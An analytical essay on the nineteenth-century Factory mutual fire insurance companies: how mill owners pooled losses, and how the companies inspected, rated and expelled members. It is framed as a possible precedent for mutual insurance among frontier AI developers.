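# Factory mutual fire insurance as a precedent for self-regulation by AI developers

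## How New England mill owners came to insure one another

The Factory mutuals were fire insurance companies owned by the manufacturers they insured. Textile mill owners formed the first in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1835, and by 1900 the group covered about $1 billion of industrial property. Members paid into a common fund that covered their fire losses, and they got back whatever was left over. In exchange, they let inspectors into their mills and built and equipped the mills to the companies' standards. Members who fell short paid more or lost their insurance.

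Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could in principle insure one another on similar terms. Whether they would get similar results depends on why sharing losses made the mill owners more disciplined about engineering, and whether AI developers would respond the same way.

Most of the detail about the mutuals comes from Edward Atkinson's *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). Atkinson had been a director of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual since 1865 and its president since 1878, and he wrote partly to persuade other insurers to copy his methods, so his claims need checking against other evidence where it exists.

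### Why mills burned, and what insurers charged

Early textile mills contained plenty of fuel for a fire. Theodore Sande's *The Textile Factory in Pre-Civil War Rhode Island* describes cotton and wool fibres thick in the air and clinging to walls and ceilings, above floors slick with machine oil. Machines ran hot or threw sparks. Until gaslight arrived in about 1850, the artificial light came from candles and oil lamps with open flames. The buildings usually had three or four storeys, and they grew longer over time. The average Rhode Island mill was 39 feet long in the 1790s and 95 feet long in the 1830s. British owners had been using brick arches and iron beams in some of their mills since the 1790s. New England manufacturers knew about this but thought it too expensive, and they had good timber nearby.

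The fire risk was worst in the picker room, where machines opened and cleaned raw fibre. The early Factory mutuals would not insure picker rooms.

Insurers in the 1830s charged for this danger, but they seem to have priced mills as a class. Rates were rising for every mill owner, regardless of his own fire record, according to *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, a note from Hagley, the Delaware library that holds a collection of the mutuals' old insurance maps. According to Small State Big History, a Rhode Island history site, the premiums of safer mills subsidised riskier ones.

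Atkinson had heard that the first mutuals took the rate schedule of some older stock insurers (companies that shareholders own) and cut it by a quarter, which gave rates from 0.4 percent of the sum insured on some storehouses to 1.5 percent on certain mills. If the original schedule varied in the same way, stock insurers did charge different rates for storehouses and mills, but they apparently did not charge less for a well-kept mill than for a neglected one. Some did not want to insure mills at all. Around 1850 Atkinson asked the president of a prosperous Boston fire insurer whether he would cover cotton mills, and the man joked that he would insure them "to burn up at a very low rate", but not against fire at any rate.

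Korte (2012), writing for the Library of Congress about a Massachusetts life insurer chartered in 1835, describes a country then in the middle of a property bubble, which federal deposits in favoured banks had helped to inflate. Hagley's claim that an economic depression raised premiums that year is therefore doubtful. If mill rates did climb in 1835, they climbed for another reason.

### Allen's mill and the refusal

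The Rhode Island Historical Society's *Zachariah Allen Papers* (1989) records that Allen went into woollen manufacturing in 1822. He built a mill on the Woonasquatucket River outside Providence, using what came to be called slow-burning construction: thick timbers, solid plank floors and no hidden spaces. A heavy beam chars on the outside but holds up the floor long after a light joist would have failed, and fire cannot spread unseen through a floor without hollows. Allen also set the roof shingles in mortar. RPS Online's biographical sketch, *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, adds a fire wall around the picker room, a rotary fire pump, copper-riveted hose, and central heating in place of stoves among the machines.

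Popular accounts often say that Allen's mills also had sprinkler systems, which is almost certainly wrong. Hagley and Small State Big History both make this claim, and the second puts a system in the mill of 1822. FM, the mutuals' present-day successor, would have every reason to credit its founder with sprinklers, but its *Our history* dates the introduction of the fire sprinkler to 1874. Atkinson recalled that the mutuals gave automatic sprinklers little or no attention before 1878. Neither RPS Online's list nor the description of the mill in the National Park Service's *National Register of Historic Places Inventory* includes sprinklers. The story may have come from a perforated pipe that somebody had to turn on by hand, though neither Hagley nor Small State Big History describes one.

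Allen championed slow-burning construction early and loudly, but his claim to have built the first such mill has also weakened. Sande called the building the earliest known example in the National Register form he prepared in 1971. In a later article, he identified a Woonsocket mill of 1827 as the earliest Rhode Island case, thought the first mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, might have used the method in 1822, and pointed to what looked like the same construction in a Gloucestershire mill of 1816. SAH Archipedia's *Condominiums and Offices (Allendale Mill and Company Store)*, an entry in an online guide to American buildings, now calls the mill "merely a pioneer exemplar".

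He then took the less common step of asking his insurer for a lower premium, and the insurer refused. The accounts agree on this but are vague about when it happened. Small State Big History says he applied promptly after he built the mill, which would put the refusal some thirteen years before he founded a company because of it. SAH Archipedia mentions his efforts at this and other factories, so he may have asked more than once. The story also comes mainly from later accounts. The Rhode Island Historical Society's calendar of his letters from the 1830s lists many about wool tariffs, rents and banking but none to or from an insurer, although there may be more in his diaries.

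In 1835 Allen and other local owners who had taken similar precautions founded the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company. It would insure only mills with good fire protection and return any unspent premium at the end of a policy term. Choosing members was easy at first because, as Hagley points out, owners in the same district knew who was careful.

Mutual insurance existed before Allen. Benjamin Franklin and his fellow firefighters had started a successful mutual company in 1752, according to NAMIC, the American mutual insurers' trade association. The new idea in 1835 was to make the quality of the factory a condition of membership.

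### What changes when the customers own the insurer

A stock insurer's shareholders put up capital, collect premiums and keep what remains after fire losses and expenses. If a mill owner buys a pump and halves his chance of a serious fire, the shareholders keep the saving unless the insurer cuts his rate. In a mutual, the policyholders are the owners, so the saving comes back to them as returned premium. Each member also has a reason to want other members to buy pumps, because a fire at any member's mill reduces the premium returned to him.

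That interest was weaker than it may seem. People have less reason to take care when someone else will pay for the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. An insured mill owner who puts off replacing rotten hose is an example. When Atkinson was asked to inspect large establishments that his companies did not insure, he kept finding "worthless hose hung up to satisfy the 'insurance man'". Joining a mutual does little to fix this. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual issued its first policies, in 1850 and 1851, to 110 members. If they had all held equal shares, each would have paid less than one percent of the insured cost of his own fire, and the other 109 would have paid the rest. He still had to worry about stopped looms and lost customers, but so did a mill owner insured by a stock company. Shared ownership gave the members a motive to police one another, but something else had to provide the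 policing.

The picker rooms provide rough evidence of what owners did when nobody else would pay for their losses. Atkinson found no sign that any other company insured these rooms, and concluded that the owners had probably carried the risk themselves. The owners protected them much more heavily than the main mills, and by his calculation the rooms then lost less in proportion to their value, which is consistent with moral hazard. However, he gives no figures with the claim. The mutuals' loss records would cover picker rooms only from the time they began to insure them, so the comparison may describe a later period, when the mutuals already insured the rooms.

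Adverse selection is a different problem, in which the riskiest applicants tend to be the most eager to buy insurance at an average price. Suppose two mills are each insured for $20,000. The careful one has a 0.5% chance of burning down in a given year and the careless one a 2% chance, so their expected annual losses are $100 and $400. An insurer that can't or won't tell them apart must charge both about $250 before expenses, which is a bargain for the careless owner but $150 a year too much for the careful one. If the careful owner leaves, the insurer collects $250 against an expected loss of $400 and has to raise its price.

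Allen was a careful owner, and the Manufacturers Mutual insured owners like him. Adverse selection worked to the members' advantage because the company began with mills that were already safer than average. Low losses in the early years therefore do not by themselves prove that the company made its mills safer.

The Factory mutuals sold first-party insurance, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own property, such as burned looms or ruined cloth. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people he has harmed, as when sparks from his mill burn a neighbour's barn and a court makes him pay for it. A mill owner who neglected his fire hose put his own mill at risk, so he was easier to persuade to maintain it.

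### From one company to FM

The Manufacturers Mutual was too small to insure a large mill alone. It limited itself to $15,000 on any single risk, meaning a building or group of buildings that one fire could destroy. Allen therefore set up a second company in 1848, the Rhode Island Mutual, with the same limit. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual followed in 1850. Atkinson believed that James Read had urged its creation, while Hagley says that Allen talked a Boston colleague into it. The Boston company would take $30,000 on a single risk. Its premiums on the policies of 1850 and 1851 came to only $33,320, so one total loss at the limit would have used up nine-tenths of the cash, and the founders relied on their power to call for more money from the members.

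Having several companies solved part of the problem. Mill treasurers commonly left all their insurance to Edward Manton of the Rhode Island Mutual, who placed two parts with the Boston company and one part with each of the other senior mutuals. Four more companies appeared between 1854 and 1860, and another eleven between 1868 and 1887, the last two for rubber manufacturers and paper mills. The total at risk grew from under $200 million in early 1878 to about $1 billion by 1900. *Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies maps and plans* (Ruminski, 2019) traces the mutuals' spread from New England textiles to a wide range of industries across the United States and Canada. The number of companies peaked at 42, and mergers had cut it to three by 1987. In 1999 (Hagley says 1998), those three became the insurer now called FM. FM says it covers one in three of the Fortune 1000, the largest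 American companies by revenue.

### The Chicago and Boston fires

In October 1871 fire destroyed the centre of Chicago, and in November 1872 another burned much of Boston's business district. Stock insurers with a lot of city business had written policies on warehouses and shops that stood side by side. Each policy looked modest, but a fire that spread across streets could bring claims on hundreds of them at once. Some insurers owed more than their premiums and capital could cover and went bankrupt, leaving merchants with policies that were worth little.

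Atkinson thought that if the mill owners had depended on ordinary insurers, a large part of their policies would have become worthless after each fire. He did not say how many insurers failed, but he reported that the Boston fire "wrecked" the company whose president had joked with him about cotton mills.

The mutuals survived without demanding extra payments from their members. The property they insured was spread over many mill sites and factory towns, and their limit on each risk kept the loss from any one fire small enough to absorb. Fires also rarely spread from one risk to another. Looking back in 1900, Atkinson could find only five that had done so and caused considerable damage to the second, none of them in a large factory city. Some members may still have been exposed in 1871 and 1872, because the biggest mills needed more cover than the mutuals could give and bought the rest from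 stock insurers.

Atkinson credited the mutuals' long success to a lesson that members learned quickly, that only owners and occupants can prevent fires. But his own account suggests that scattered mills and low limits explain the mutuals' survival in the disasters of 1871 and 1872 better than engineering does. Before 1878, he wrote, the mutuals had no classification of risks and no tables of past losses, and a company's president or secretary inspected the mills only about once a year.

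## How members paid: deposits, returned surplus and liability to assessment

A member of a Factory mutual paid for his insurance before anybody knew what it would cost. At the start of the policy term he put down a deposit premium in cash, set as a percentage of the sum he wanted to insure. The company paid for members' fires and its own expenses out of the deposits. When the policy expired, it gave back what it had not spent as returned premium, which Atkinson called a dividend. If the deposits fell short, it could demand an extra payment, called an assessment. So for any one term:

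net cost = deposit premium − returned premium + assessment

If the company kept no reserve, a member who had put in one percent of the deposits ended up paying one percent of the losses and expenses, whether he got some of his deposit back or had to pay more.

According to Atkinson's figures, the 110 members of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual insured property for $3,320,560 on its policies of 1850 and 1851 and deposited $33,320, or about $1.00 for every $100 insured. The average member had $30,187 of insurance and a deposit of $303. Over the company's first fifty years, its losses averaged 16.5 cents per $100 insured. At that rate, fires would have used up about $50 of the $303 in a typical year.

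### How much came back

Atkinson gave no percentages for returned premium, but his loss figures limit how much members could have received. With deposits of $1.00 per $100 of insurance and losses of 16.5 cents, members could have got back no more than about 83 percent of their deposits in an average year, and less after expenses. In 1878 the company collected $366,000 on $43 million of insurance, or 85 cents per $100, which would put the maximum at about 81 percent. Early members probably got back less than these figures suggest, because the loss figure is a fifty-year average that includes later decades, when losses were lower.

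Massachusetts's *Fifth Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioners*, published in January 1860, provides some outside evidence. It gives the 1859 cash accounts of 64 mutual fire companies of all kinds. Together they took in $905,800 in premiums, paid $376,166 for fires and $200,015 in expenses, and returned $264,163 to policyholders, or 29 cents per dollar of premium. It was a bad year, in which the state's mutual fire companies paid far more for fires than in the year before.

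The Boston company could probably afford to return more than that, because its deposits were much larger in relation to its losses. Massachusetts mutuals generally collected 28 cents per $100 insured in 1859 and paid out 17 cents in losses. The Boston company also employed no agents and paid no commissions. If its expenses still took the same 22 percent of premiums as those of the 64 companies, the average member would have got back about $186 of his $303, or roughly 60 percent, for a net cost of $117. This estimate is rough, since the company also had to pay for inspections and may have kept some money in reserve.

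Directors had to decide how much surplus to return and how much to keep. Under *Section 80* of Massachusetts's current insurance law, the directors of a mutual fire company vote on the percentage to return. They can set different percentages for different kinds of risk if the insurance commissioner approves.

A mutual and its members may later dispute money it has held back. The charter of Factory Mutual, the company now known as FM, provides for a surplus to meet extraordinary losses. The company refused to give Kimberly-Clark, which had been with it and its predecessor for about 30 years, a share of a $325 million distribution. The Fifth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, agreed with a lower court that this was a breach of contract. Kimberly-Clark was entitled to a share because it had been a policyholder and a member in good standing on the date that determined who would be paid.

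FM still returns premium to its members. It has announced a record credit of $1.5 billion, which it will deduct from members' premiums on policies renewing between June 2026 and June 2027. The credit is 10 percent for members of less than five years, 15 percent for those of five to ten years, and 17.5 percent for those of ten to fifteen years, so the longer a member has stayed, the more it gives up by leaving.

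### Notes and assessments

If the Boston company of 1850–51 had suffered two total losses at the $30,000 limit, it would have been $26,680 short even before expenses. The average member would have had to pay another $243, about 80 percent of what he had already paid.

Promissory notes let the company collect such sums. In 1878 members were still signing notes that bound them to pay five times their cash premium in an emergency. On the same terms, the average member of 1850–51 would have owed up to $1,515 on top of the $303 premium, for a total of about 6 percent of the sum insured. The notes and cash together would have come to about $200,000, enough to cover six total losses if every member paid.

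The Massachusetts Insurance Commissioners wrote that policyholders wanted protection from assessment "almost as much as against fire", and their accounts help explain why. Across all 64 companies, assessments came to only 3.5 percent of premiums, but they could be very heavy for the policyholders who had to pay them. In 1859 the Farmers' company of Georgetown took in about $670 in premiums and $10,165 in assessments, fifteen times as much. The Fayette company of Lawrence collected $4,257 in premiums and another $3,000 in assessments.

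Officers of some mutuals tried to win customers by personally guaranteeing them against assessment. The commissioners wanted the legislature to ban this. An officer who had given such a guarantee would be reluctant to call an assessment even when it was his duty, and customers might think the guarantee came from the company.

According to Atkinson, neither the Boston company nor any of the associated Factory mutuals made an assessment between 1850 and 1900. This period excludes the Manufacturers Mutual's first fifteen years, and his account might omit a mutual that had failed and left the association. The record is still striking compared with that of the ordinary mutuals. By 1878 Atkinson considered the notes superfluous, and the companies sought a change in the law so that members would become liable to assessment by accepting their policies, without having to sign notes.

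### How much to risk on one mill

Atkinson wanted the company to have enough cash that members could almost forget about assessments. His rule was that yearly premium income should be three to four times the most the company could lose on any single risk. The Boston company's income was 1.1 times this limit in 1850–51, 2.3 times by 1865 ($114,537 against $50,000) and 4.6 times in 1878 ($366,000 against $80,000).

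Atkinson argued that a policy's safety depended on its size relative to the income of the company behind it. By his reasoning, a $200,000 policy from a company with $900,000 of income was as safe as a $20,000 policy from one with $90,000. Many members looked only at the size of the policy and ignored the company's income, because they did not want to rely too heavily on one company.

The arithmetic supports him if the two companies charge the same rates and insure similar mills. At $1.00 per $100, the larger company insures $90 million and the smaller one $9 million, and each total equals 450 risks of that company's maximum size. If the same number burn, each company loses the same share of its income. Putting the business into fewer, larger companies also saves on expenses. The Massachusetts Insurance Commissioners took a similar view in 1860, writing that the state would be better off with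 a quarter as many insurers because liability to assessment would then almost disappear.

A simple model shows roughly how much safer the higher ratio made a company. It assumes that every risk is at the limit, every fire destroys the whole risk, fires are independent, and losses average 16.5 cents per $100. It ignores expenses. Under these assumptions, a company with 450 risks would use up its yearly income only if at least five burned in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.1 percent. The Boston company of 1850–51 had the equivalent of about 110 full-sized risks, and two fires in a year would have used up its income. The probability of that is about 1.5 percent a year, or about 10 percent if early losses were three times the later average. So the company may have needed some luck to get through its first few years without an assessment.

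The limit mattered because a small share of fires caused most of the losses. Of the 1,927 fires the Boston company paid for in fifty years, about 130 cost it $5,000 or more each, and those accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total it paid.

It also capped the total insurance the mutuals could offer a big mill. There were seven senior companies in 1865. Manton's usual division gave the Boston company a double share, so when it insured its full $50,000, the other six insured $25,000 each, for a total of $200,000. The owner of a $250,000 mill would have had to buy the last $50,000 from stock insurers.

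Certain stock insurers agreed to take this excess at the mutuals' rate, but they paid no dividend. At $1.00 per $100, the owner would have paid $500 for the last $50,000 of cover and got nothing back. He would have deposited the same $500 for each $50,000 placed with the mutuals, but if they returned 60 percent, that cover would have cost him $200.

### A member's share of his own fire

Growth made the fund safer, but it also reduced the share of his own loss that each member paid. An average member in 1850–51 who lost his mill and collected $30,000 would have paid 1/110 of that, or about $273, through a smaller return of surplus or an assessment.

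A member's share of a loss depended on his deposit rather than on the number of members, so an owner with more insurance bore more of his own loss. But the limit on a single risk kept that share small. In 1850–51 a mill insured up to the $30,000 limit made up 0.9 percent of everything the Boston company insured. In 1878 a mill insured up to the $80,000 limit made up 0.19 percent, and its owner would have paid about $150 towards his own $80,000 loss.

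Atkinson's rule made it unavoidable that each owner bore little of his own loss. With rates at $1.00 per $100 and income at three to four times the limit on a single risk, the largest risk was between 0.25 and 0.33 percent of the total value insured. In a much smaller pool, each owner would have borne more of his own loss. With ten equal members, for example, each would have borne a tenth, but one destroyed mill would have used up ten years of everybody's deposits.

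Suppose a member can spend $100 a year on good hose and its upkeep, and this cuts the yearly chance of losing his $30,000 mill from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The pool then saves an average of $150 a year, so the hose is worth buying for the membership as a whole. But the member's own share of that saving is about $1.36, so he won't spend the $100 if he considers only what his insurance costs him.

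*A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard* (Smith and Stutzer, 1995) argues that mutuals arose as an efficient way to deal with moral hazard and uncertainty about aggregate losses. But a saving of $1.36 a year at the Boston Manufacturers Mutual can't have done much to reduce moral hazard.

A fire could also stop the looms and lose the owner customers, which gave him a stronger reason to buy the hose. Atkinson wrote that interrupting a profitable business often did more harm than the property loss. If the stoppage cost this owner another $30,000 that nobody would reimburse, the hose would save him an extra $150 a year on average, enough to make it worth buying. It would save him more than it cost as long as his uninsured loss was more than about $20,000.

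Some owners also had gaps in their cover without knowing it, because older policies insured buildings, machinery and stock for separate sums. In one of the first losses Atkinson settled, the owner had insured the buildings for too much and the rest for too little. He had paid enough premium for full cover but had to bear a considerable part of the loss himself. The mutuals later introduced blanket policies, which insured a whole building or group of buildings for a single sum. These were fairer to members, but they removed one more loss that an owner might have feared.

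Stock insurers' customers faced uninsured losses too. Atkinson's inspections of members' city premises, made at their request, help show what the mutuals added. He sometimes found hazards there "of the grossest kind", and said that he would have deserved dismissal for tolerating them in the same men's mills. City warehouses differed from mills, and their owners may have had less business to lose from a fire. But these owners already knew how to prevent fires, and did not use this knowledge where no mutual could insist on it.

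In the mills, the company could insist because it could inspect a mill and end the owner's membership by refusing to renew his policy if he neglected it. If the mutuals charged three-quarters of the stock rate, as Atkinson had heard, an owner with a $303 deposit would have paid a stock insurer about $404. With 60 percent of his deposit returned, he paid the mutual about $117 net. Losing his membership would therefore have cost him nearly $290 a year, assuming a stock insurer would take him at all. Even if the stock insurer charged only the mutuals' rate, he would have lost about $186 a year because it paid no dividend. Both sums are well above the $100 for the hose, so the threat could work if he believed the company would find out and act.

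The company used the same power against dishonest claims. Atkinson could remember only two or three members who seemed to be trying to collect more than they had lost. The company paid them what it owed and refused to renew their policies. Other members were honest even when it was against their financial interest. Park Brothers of Pittsburgh, for example, refunded nearly $10,000 after they cleared the wreckage and found that machinery written off as destroyed was in fair condition.

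Stock insurers could also refuse careless customers, and by 1900 Atkinson thought they were doing so "with excellent results". Members of a mutual kept the savings from turning away a bad risk, but many still did not see the company's interests as their own. Atkinson wrote that the hardest part of a mutual president's job was overcoming the owners' antagonism towards their insurers.

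## How mills were admitted, inspected, rated and expelled

Factory mutuals sent out no agents to look for business, so an owner who wanted to join had to approach the company himself. FM traces the modern insurance category of "highly protected risk" property to the founders' rule about which mills they would insure. By 1900 the companies had a fairly elaborate way of deciding which factories qualified. Atkinson's remarks give the main steps, though he never set out the whole procedure in one place. Some of the mutuals' drawings and fire reports also survive.

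### From application to first policy

Insurers worked from plans of the mills. Atkinson carried a roll of plans when he sought insurance for a cotton mill, and the Factory mutuals later drew their own through a shared office. Ruminski catalogued seventy of these plans, drawn between 1893 and 1942. Most are single sheets with a site plan, an angled view of the buildings, colour washes to mark the building materials, and a printed summary of the plant and its fire protection.

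Associated Mutual Insurance Companies' *The Boston Mfg. Co., 1901 (Cotton Mill), Waltham, Mass* (1922) is a plan of a cotton mill that gives the dimensions of the buildings and the use of each floor. It also covers the mill's power, fuel, stock and products, and describes its water sources and fire equipment at length. Surveyor W. G. Ball visited in April 1922, and the mill supplied more information in July. The sheet replaced an earlier plan, and one of its two known copies has changes pasted onto it.

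Owners had good reason to check that the company's records were complete. Occasionally a fire damaged an outbuilding that the owner thought he had insured but the company did not know about, and Atkinson reluctantly declined to pay.

Owners could learn the company's standards before they applied. The company gave prospective members free circulars, model plans for mills, storehouses and machine shops, and lists of manufacturers whose pumps and hose it accepted. It required every property to have two sources of water, each sufficient by itself. An owner about to build could follow the plans from the start, while the owner of an old mill might have to alter the building.

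The company also judged the people who ran the mill. Atkinson thought a mutual had to be as sure of "the quality of the management and the men in charge" as of the building. The later companies insured factories far beyond the founders' circle of acquaintances, so they must have relied more on what inspectors told them.

### Yearly visits and quarterly inspections

Before 1878, company presidents and secretaries visited the mills yearly, usually a few weeks before a policy ran out. The timing helped them bargain, because the owner needed a renewal, but it also made the visits predictable. An owner could clear his yard and replace his hose beforehand, then neglect upkeep for most of the next year. Atkinson called these inspections "desultory". Manton and William Whiting, the Boston company's secretary, carried much of what the companies knew about individual mills in their heads.

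Yearly inspection became harder to defend as mills grew taller, their floors grew larger and their machines ran faster. Under Atkinson's presidency, Whiting took charge of a new system of quarterly inspections. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and lasts until the next visit, it goes unnoticed for an average of six months under yearly inspection and about six weeks under quarterly inspection.

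The insurers jointly employed the inspectors. At first the Boston company kept the accounts, and all the senior companies and some of the junior ones paid in proportion to the service they received. Later the companies formed an association for joint inspection, which kept its own books and charged its costs to all of them. The companies' executive officers met every month.

Sharing the cost of inspections made sense because several companies insured the same mill. Under Manton's usual division, most of them held an eighth of the insurance. A company with that share that sent its own inspector would have paid the full cost of an extra inspection but gained only an eighth of what the inspection saved. Companies acting separately would probably have inspected too little.

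One inspector had been an assistant engineer in the Boston fire department, where he used to show Atkinson dangerous buildings in which he might have to risk his life because he could not get any authority to fix them. An inspector for the mutuals could report a similar hazard to a company that could cancel the owner's policy.

Mill owners did not hire their own inspectors, which removed one reason for inspectors to go easy on them. But mill men sat on the insurance companies' boards, so the people who set the standards had to live with them and also had friends and businesses to protect. When Atkinson joined the Boston company's board in 1865, he was also arranging insurance for seven corporations that he served as treasurer or assistant treasurer.

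The company also gave owners forms for inspecting their own mills and reporting the results. Atkinson does not say how often owners filled in the forms, or whether the inspectors compared the owners' reports with their own findings.

Atkinson describes one check on the company's own judgement. After many years working together, he and Whiting separately graded every risk on their list from one to five. They differed by two points on only one, where Whiting knew of hazards that Atkinson had missed, and by one point on fewer than ten. They agreed on all the others.

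Their agreement is weaker evidence of good officers and good inspections than Atkinson thought. He worked mainly from the reports of inspectors whom Whiting supervised, so both men could easily have missed a hazard that the inspectors overlooked. The agreement shows that they applied much the same standard. To show that the standard identified the mills most likely to burn, they would have had to compare the grades with later fires, and Atkinson mentions no such comparison.

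### Ten classes of mill

In 1879 the Boston company began using its loss records to set rates. It sorted its risks into ten classes and calculated each class's losses since 1850 as a share of the insurance it had granted and of the premiums it had received. Losses had used up more than 60 percent of premiums in one class but only 10 percent in another.

For every $1,000 members paid in premiums, fires cost the company over $600 in the worst class and $100 in the best. If the company returned the same percentage of premium to everyone, owners in the best class were paying for a good part of the other members' fires. Allen and his friends had left the stock insurers over a similar subsidy.

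The company could have closed the gap through rates alone only by changing them drastically. To bring both classes to 30 percent, for example, it would have had to double the rate for the worst class and cut the rate for the best by two-thirds. It raised rates and required more protection where losses had been heavy, and made slight concessions on some other risks.

Atkinson had good reason to be cautious, since only three of the ten classes contained enough risks to establish a rule. Suppose a class had twenty mills, each insured for $80,000 at the company's average 1878 rate of 85 cents per $100. They would pay $13,600 a year in total, so one total loss would use up nearly six years of premiums. A class's record could therefore look terrible or excellent depending on whether a single fire had happened yet. Atkinson thought that a president who relied on the statistics alone would either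 fail or treat members unfairly.

Over the next twenty years the company adjusted its rates, took on new risks and excluded poor ones. By 1900 Atkinson believed that the share of premiums that went to fire losses was about as uniform across the classes as it could be.

He does not say whether an individual mill's grade affected its rate. If it did not, careful and careless owners in the same class paid the same rate, and the company had to deal with the careless ones by other means.

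### Renewal, reduced cover and refusal

When a policy came up for renewal, the company could renew it in full, renew it with conditions, or decline to renew it. It could also reduce the amount of insurance until the owner had done the work the company wanted.

Atkinson describes a factory that had automatic sprinklers only in the rooms where workers handled loose fibre, which had been the mutuals' first standard. The Boston company renewed its policies on the factory on condition that the owner extend the sprinklers to the weaving rooms and the engine room. He contracted for that work and for a powerful new pump. In the meantime, the company took much less than its usual share of the insurance.

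Six weeks before the work was due to finish, the wooden casing around the steam engine's cylinder caught fire. Alterations to the pumps had left the existing steam pump and its pipe exposed, and the fire disabled both. The mutuals suffered the largest single loss in their history. The Boston company lost $120,000, even with its reduced share.

The company had identified the missing protection and persuaded the owner to install it, but the mill lacked that protection until the work was done. Reducing its share of the insurance limited the company's own potential loss. It may also have given the owner a reason to hurry, if he had trouble insuring the rest elsewhere.

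The company dropped other mills instead of offering them a conditional renewal. Atkinson wrote that his first duty as president was to "eliminate poor risks", and in 1878 and 1879 the company cancelled a large amount of insurance on property it could not bring up to standard. He gave no total and named no owners, so it is hard to tell how severe the cancellations were. New risks more than replaced those the company dropped, so the insurance it wrote rose from $43 million in 1878 to $44.5 million in 1879. Replacing bad mills with better ones would also have reduced losses without making any single mill safer.

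The company could lose almost any member without losing much income, since even a mill insured up to the limit in 1878 paid only about 0.2 percent of the company's premiums. A treasurer who controlled several mills had more influence, but even seven mills insured up to the limit would have brought in only 1.3 percent of the company's income.

Even so, the company may have indulged at least one large member. Atkinson disliked mills of eight or nine storeys, some of which had two more storeys inside the roof. The company dropped one large property of this type only "as soon as circumstances would permit", and the worst building on the property burned soon afterwards. Atkinson does not explain the circumstances. The company may have been waiting for the policy to expire, or it may not have wanted to offend an important owner. The owners of another such mill removed the two-storey roof, closed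 the building in at the sixth storey, and moved the machinery from the upper floors to the ground. Atkinson says this made the factory cheaper to run.

Paper mills as a class had losses far above the average. They were usually built with a long hollow roof over the papermaking machines to stop moisture from condensing above them, and Atkinson considered this one of their worst features. The company had to either persuade the owners to rebuild or stop insuring them. It chose persuasion and charged them higher rates in the meantime.

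The Paper Mill Mutual, founded in 1887, gave owners seats on its board so that they would learn how to build and protect their own mills. A director would also see what other owners' fires cost the company. According to Atkinson, the layout and construction of paper mills then changed completely, and the Boston company had no paper-mill loss above $5,000 in the ten years to 1900. He doesn't say how many paper mills it still insured. Owners also faced higher rates, the threat of exclusion and the new company all at the same time, so nobody could say which of them persuaded the owners.

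Some exclusions applied to only part of a member's property, as with the picker rooms in the early years. The Boston company later added one for bituminous coal, which can heat up and catch fire by itself when piled. With the agreement of everyone concerned, it stopped insuring the coal against such fires but continued to insure any property the coal might set alight. The company had found only one variety that had never caught fire this way, and a rule favouring it would have given its owners a monopoly and cost members more than the fires did.

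The companies did not always exclude the same hazards. Atkinson refused to insure any factory lit by gasoline or naphtha vapour, but admitted that this was not an absolute rule among the mutuals. Joint inspection gave the companies the same facts about a mill, but each board could make its own decision. An owner turned away by one company may therefore have found another that would insure him.

The few members who inflated their claims also had to leave, but only after the company had paid what it owed them and their policies had expired. Neglect seldom led to a dispute over payment. The only dispute in fifty years that Atkinson classed as litigation concerned the Pemberton Mill, which collapsed because of a defective iron post and then caught fire. The insurers questioned whether the owner's neglect had changed the risk they had agreed to cover. As far as Atkinson could learn, the parties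 went to arbitration and based the settlement on the property's value between the collapse and the fire. A careless member could therefore generally expect the company to pay for his fire, and was more likely to have trouble when he next needed a policy.

### City property

Members often asked the Boston company to insure goods they stored in city warehouses, but it refused. Atkinson explained that an owner in a crowded district might have "a very dangerous neighbor in the next" building, "over whom he has no control". A mutual could require its members to install pumps, but it had no authority over a neighboring business such as a paint shop.

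The mutuals did not refuse a mill merely because it was close to others. They insured many mills in six large factory cities, where mills stood close together along the same canals. Some directors feared that a fire there could spread widely and force the companies to call an assessment. Atkinson replied that losses in these cities were lower, in proportion to the sums insured, than at isolated mills, although he did not print the figures. Each mill had its own pumps and trained firemen, and neighbouring mills helped one another. The mutuals often inspected the neighbouring mills too.

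But the mutuals could not control what happened in the rest of the city. In one fire, two insured mills sixty feet apart burned down because the city's fire department had to divert water to protect the surrounding property. The Boston company's share of the loss was $59,137.

A much larger fire swept through Salem, Massachusetts, on June 25, 1914. Smith reported in *Salem Conflagration and Destruction of the Mills of Naumkeag Steam Cotton Co* that it destroyed about a third of the city, including the cotton company's mills. The mutuals' Inspection Department reprinted his report and sent it to members so they could learn from the disaster.

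In 1883 Atkinson had proposed a different kind of insurer for city centres. Shareholders would supply its capital, and it would install its own pumps and rooftop hydrants across a district and employ engineers to inspect the buildings. For Boston he imagined a company that would spend $300,000 of its $1 million in capital on equipment. Its hydrants could drench a burning building from the surrounding roofs, whether or not the owner had taken precautions. He was still recommending the idea in 1900, apparently because nobody had tried it.

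### Threats and persuasion

Losing membership probably cost most owners more than keeping it. Atkinson put the average cost of pumps, pipes and hydrants at no more than 1.5 percent of the property's value, and sprinklers at another 1 percent. For a $100,000 mill, that is at most $2,500.

At the average rate of 1878, the owner of that mill would have paid a deposit of $850. If he usually got 60 percent of it back, moving to a stock insurer would have cost him $510 more a year if the insurer charged the same rate, or about $790 more if it charged a third more. By staying in the mutual, he would have recovered the price of the equipment in about three to five years, not counting any fires it prevented. These figures combine prices from different years with a rough guess at the returned premium, but the saving would still be substantial even if they were well off.

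The comparison also assumes that a stock insurer would take an owner whom the mutuals had rejected. By 1900 many stock insurers were refusing careless customers too, which made it harder for a rejected owner to find another insurer. If rejected, owners of the biggest mills might also have lost the mutuals' rate on the extra cover they bought from stock insurers.

The threat of expulsion would have worked best when the company wanted something fairly cheap, such as sound hose or a second pump. An owner who had to remove several storeys from his mill faced a much larger bill, and might reasonably have decided to pay a stock insurer instead.

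Atkinson still preferred to persuade. He wanted mill managers to adopt safeguards because they understood how these protected the property, and "not because insisted upon as conditions of issuing policies of insurance". His reasons were partly practical. Even after 1878 an inspector came only about four times a year, and between visits somebody at the mill had to keep the rubbish cleared and train the men to use the pumps. An owner who cared only about passing inspection could hang up worthless hose, which its makers recommended for that purpose.

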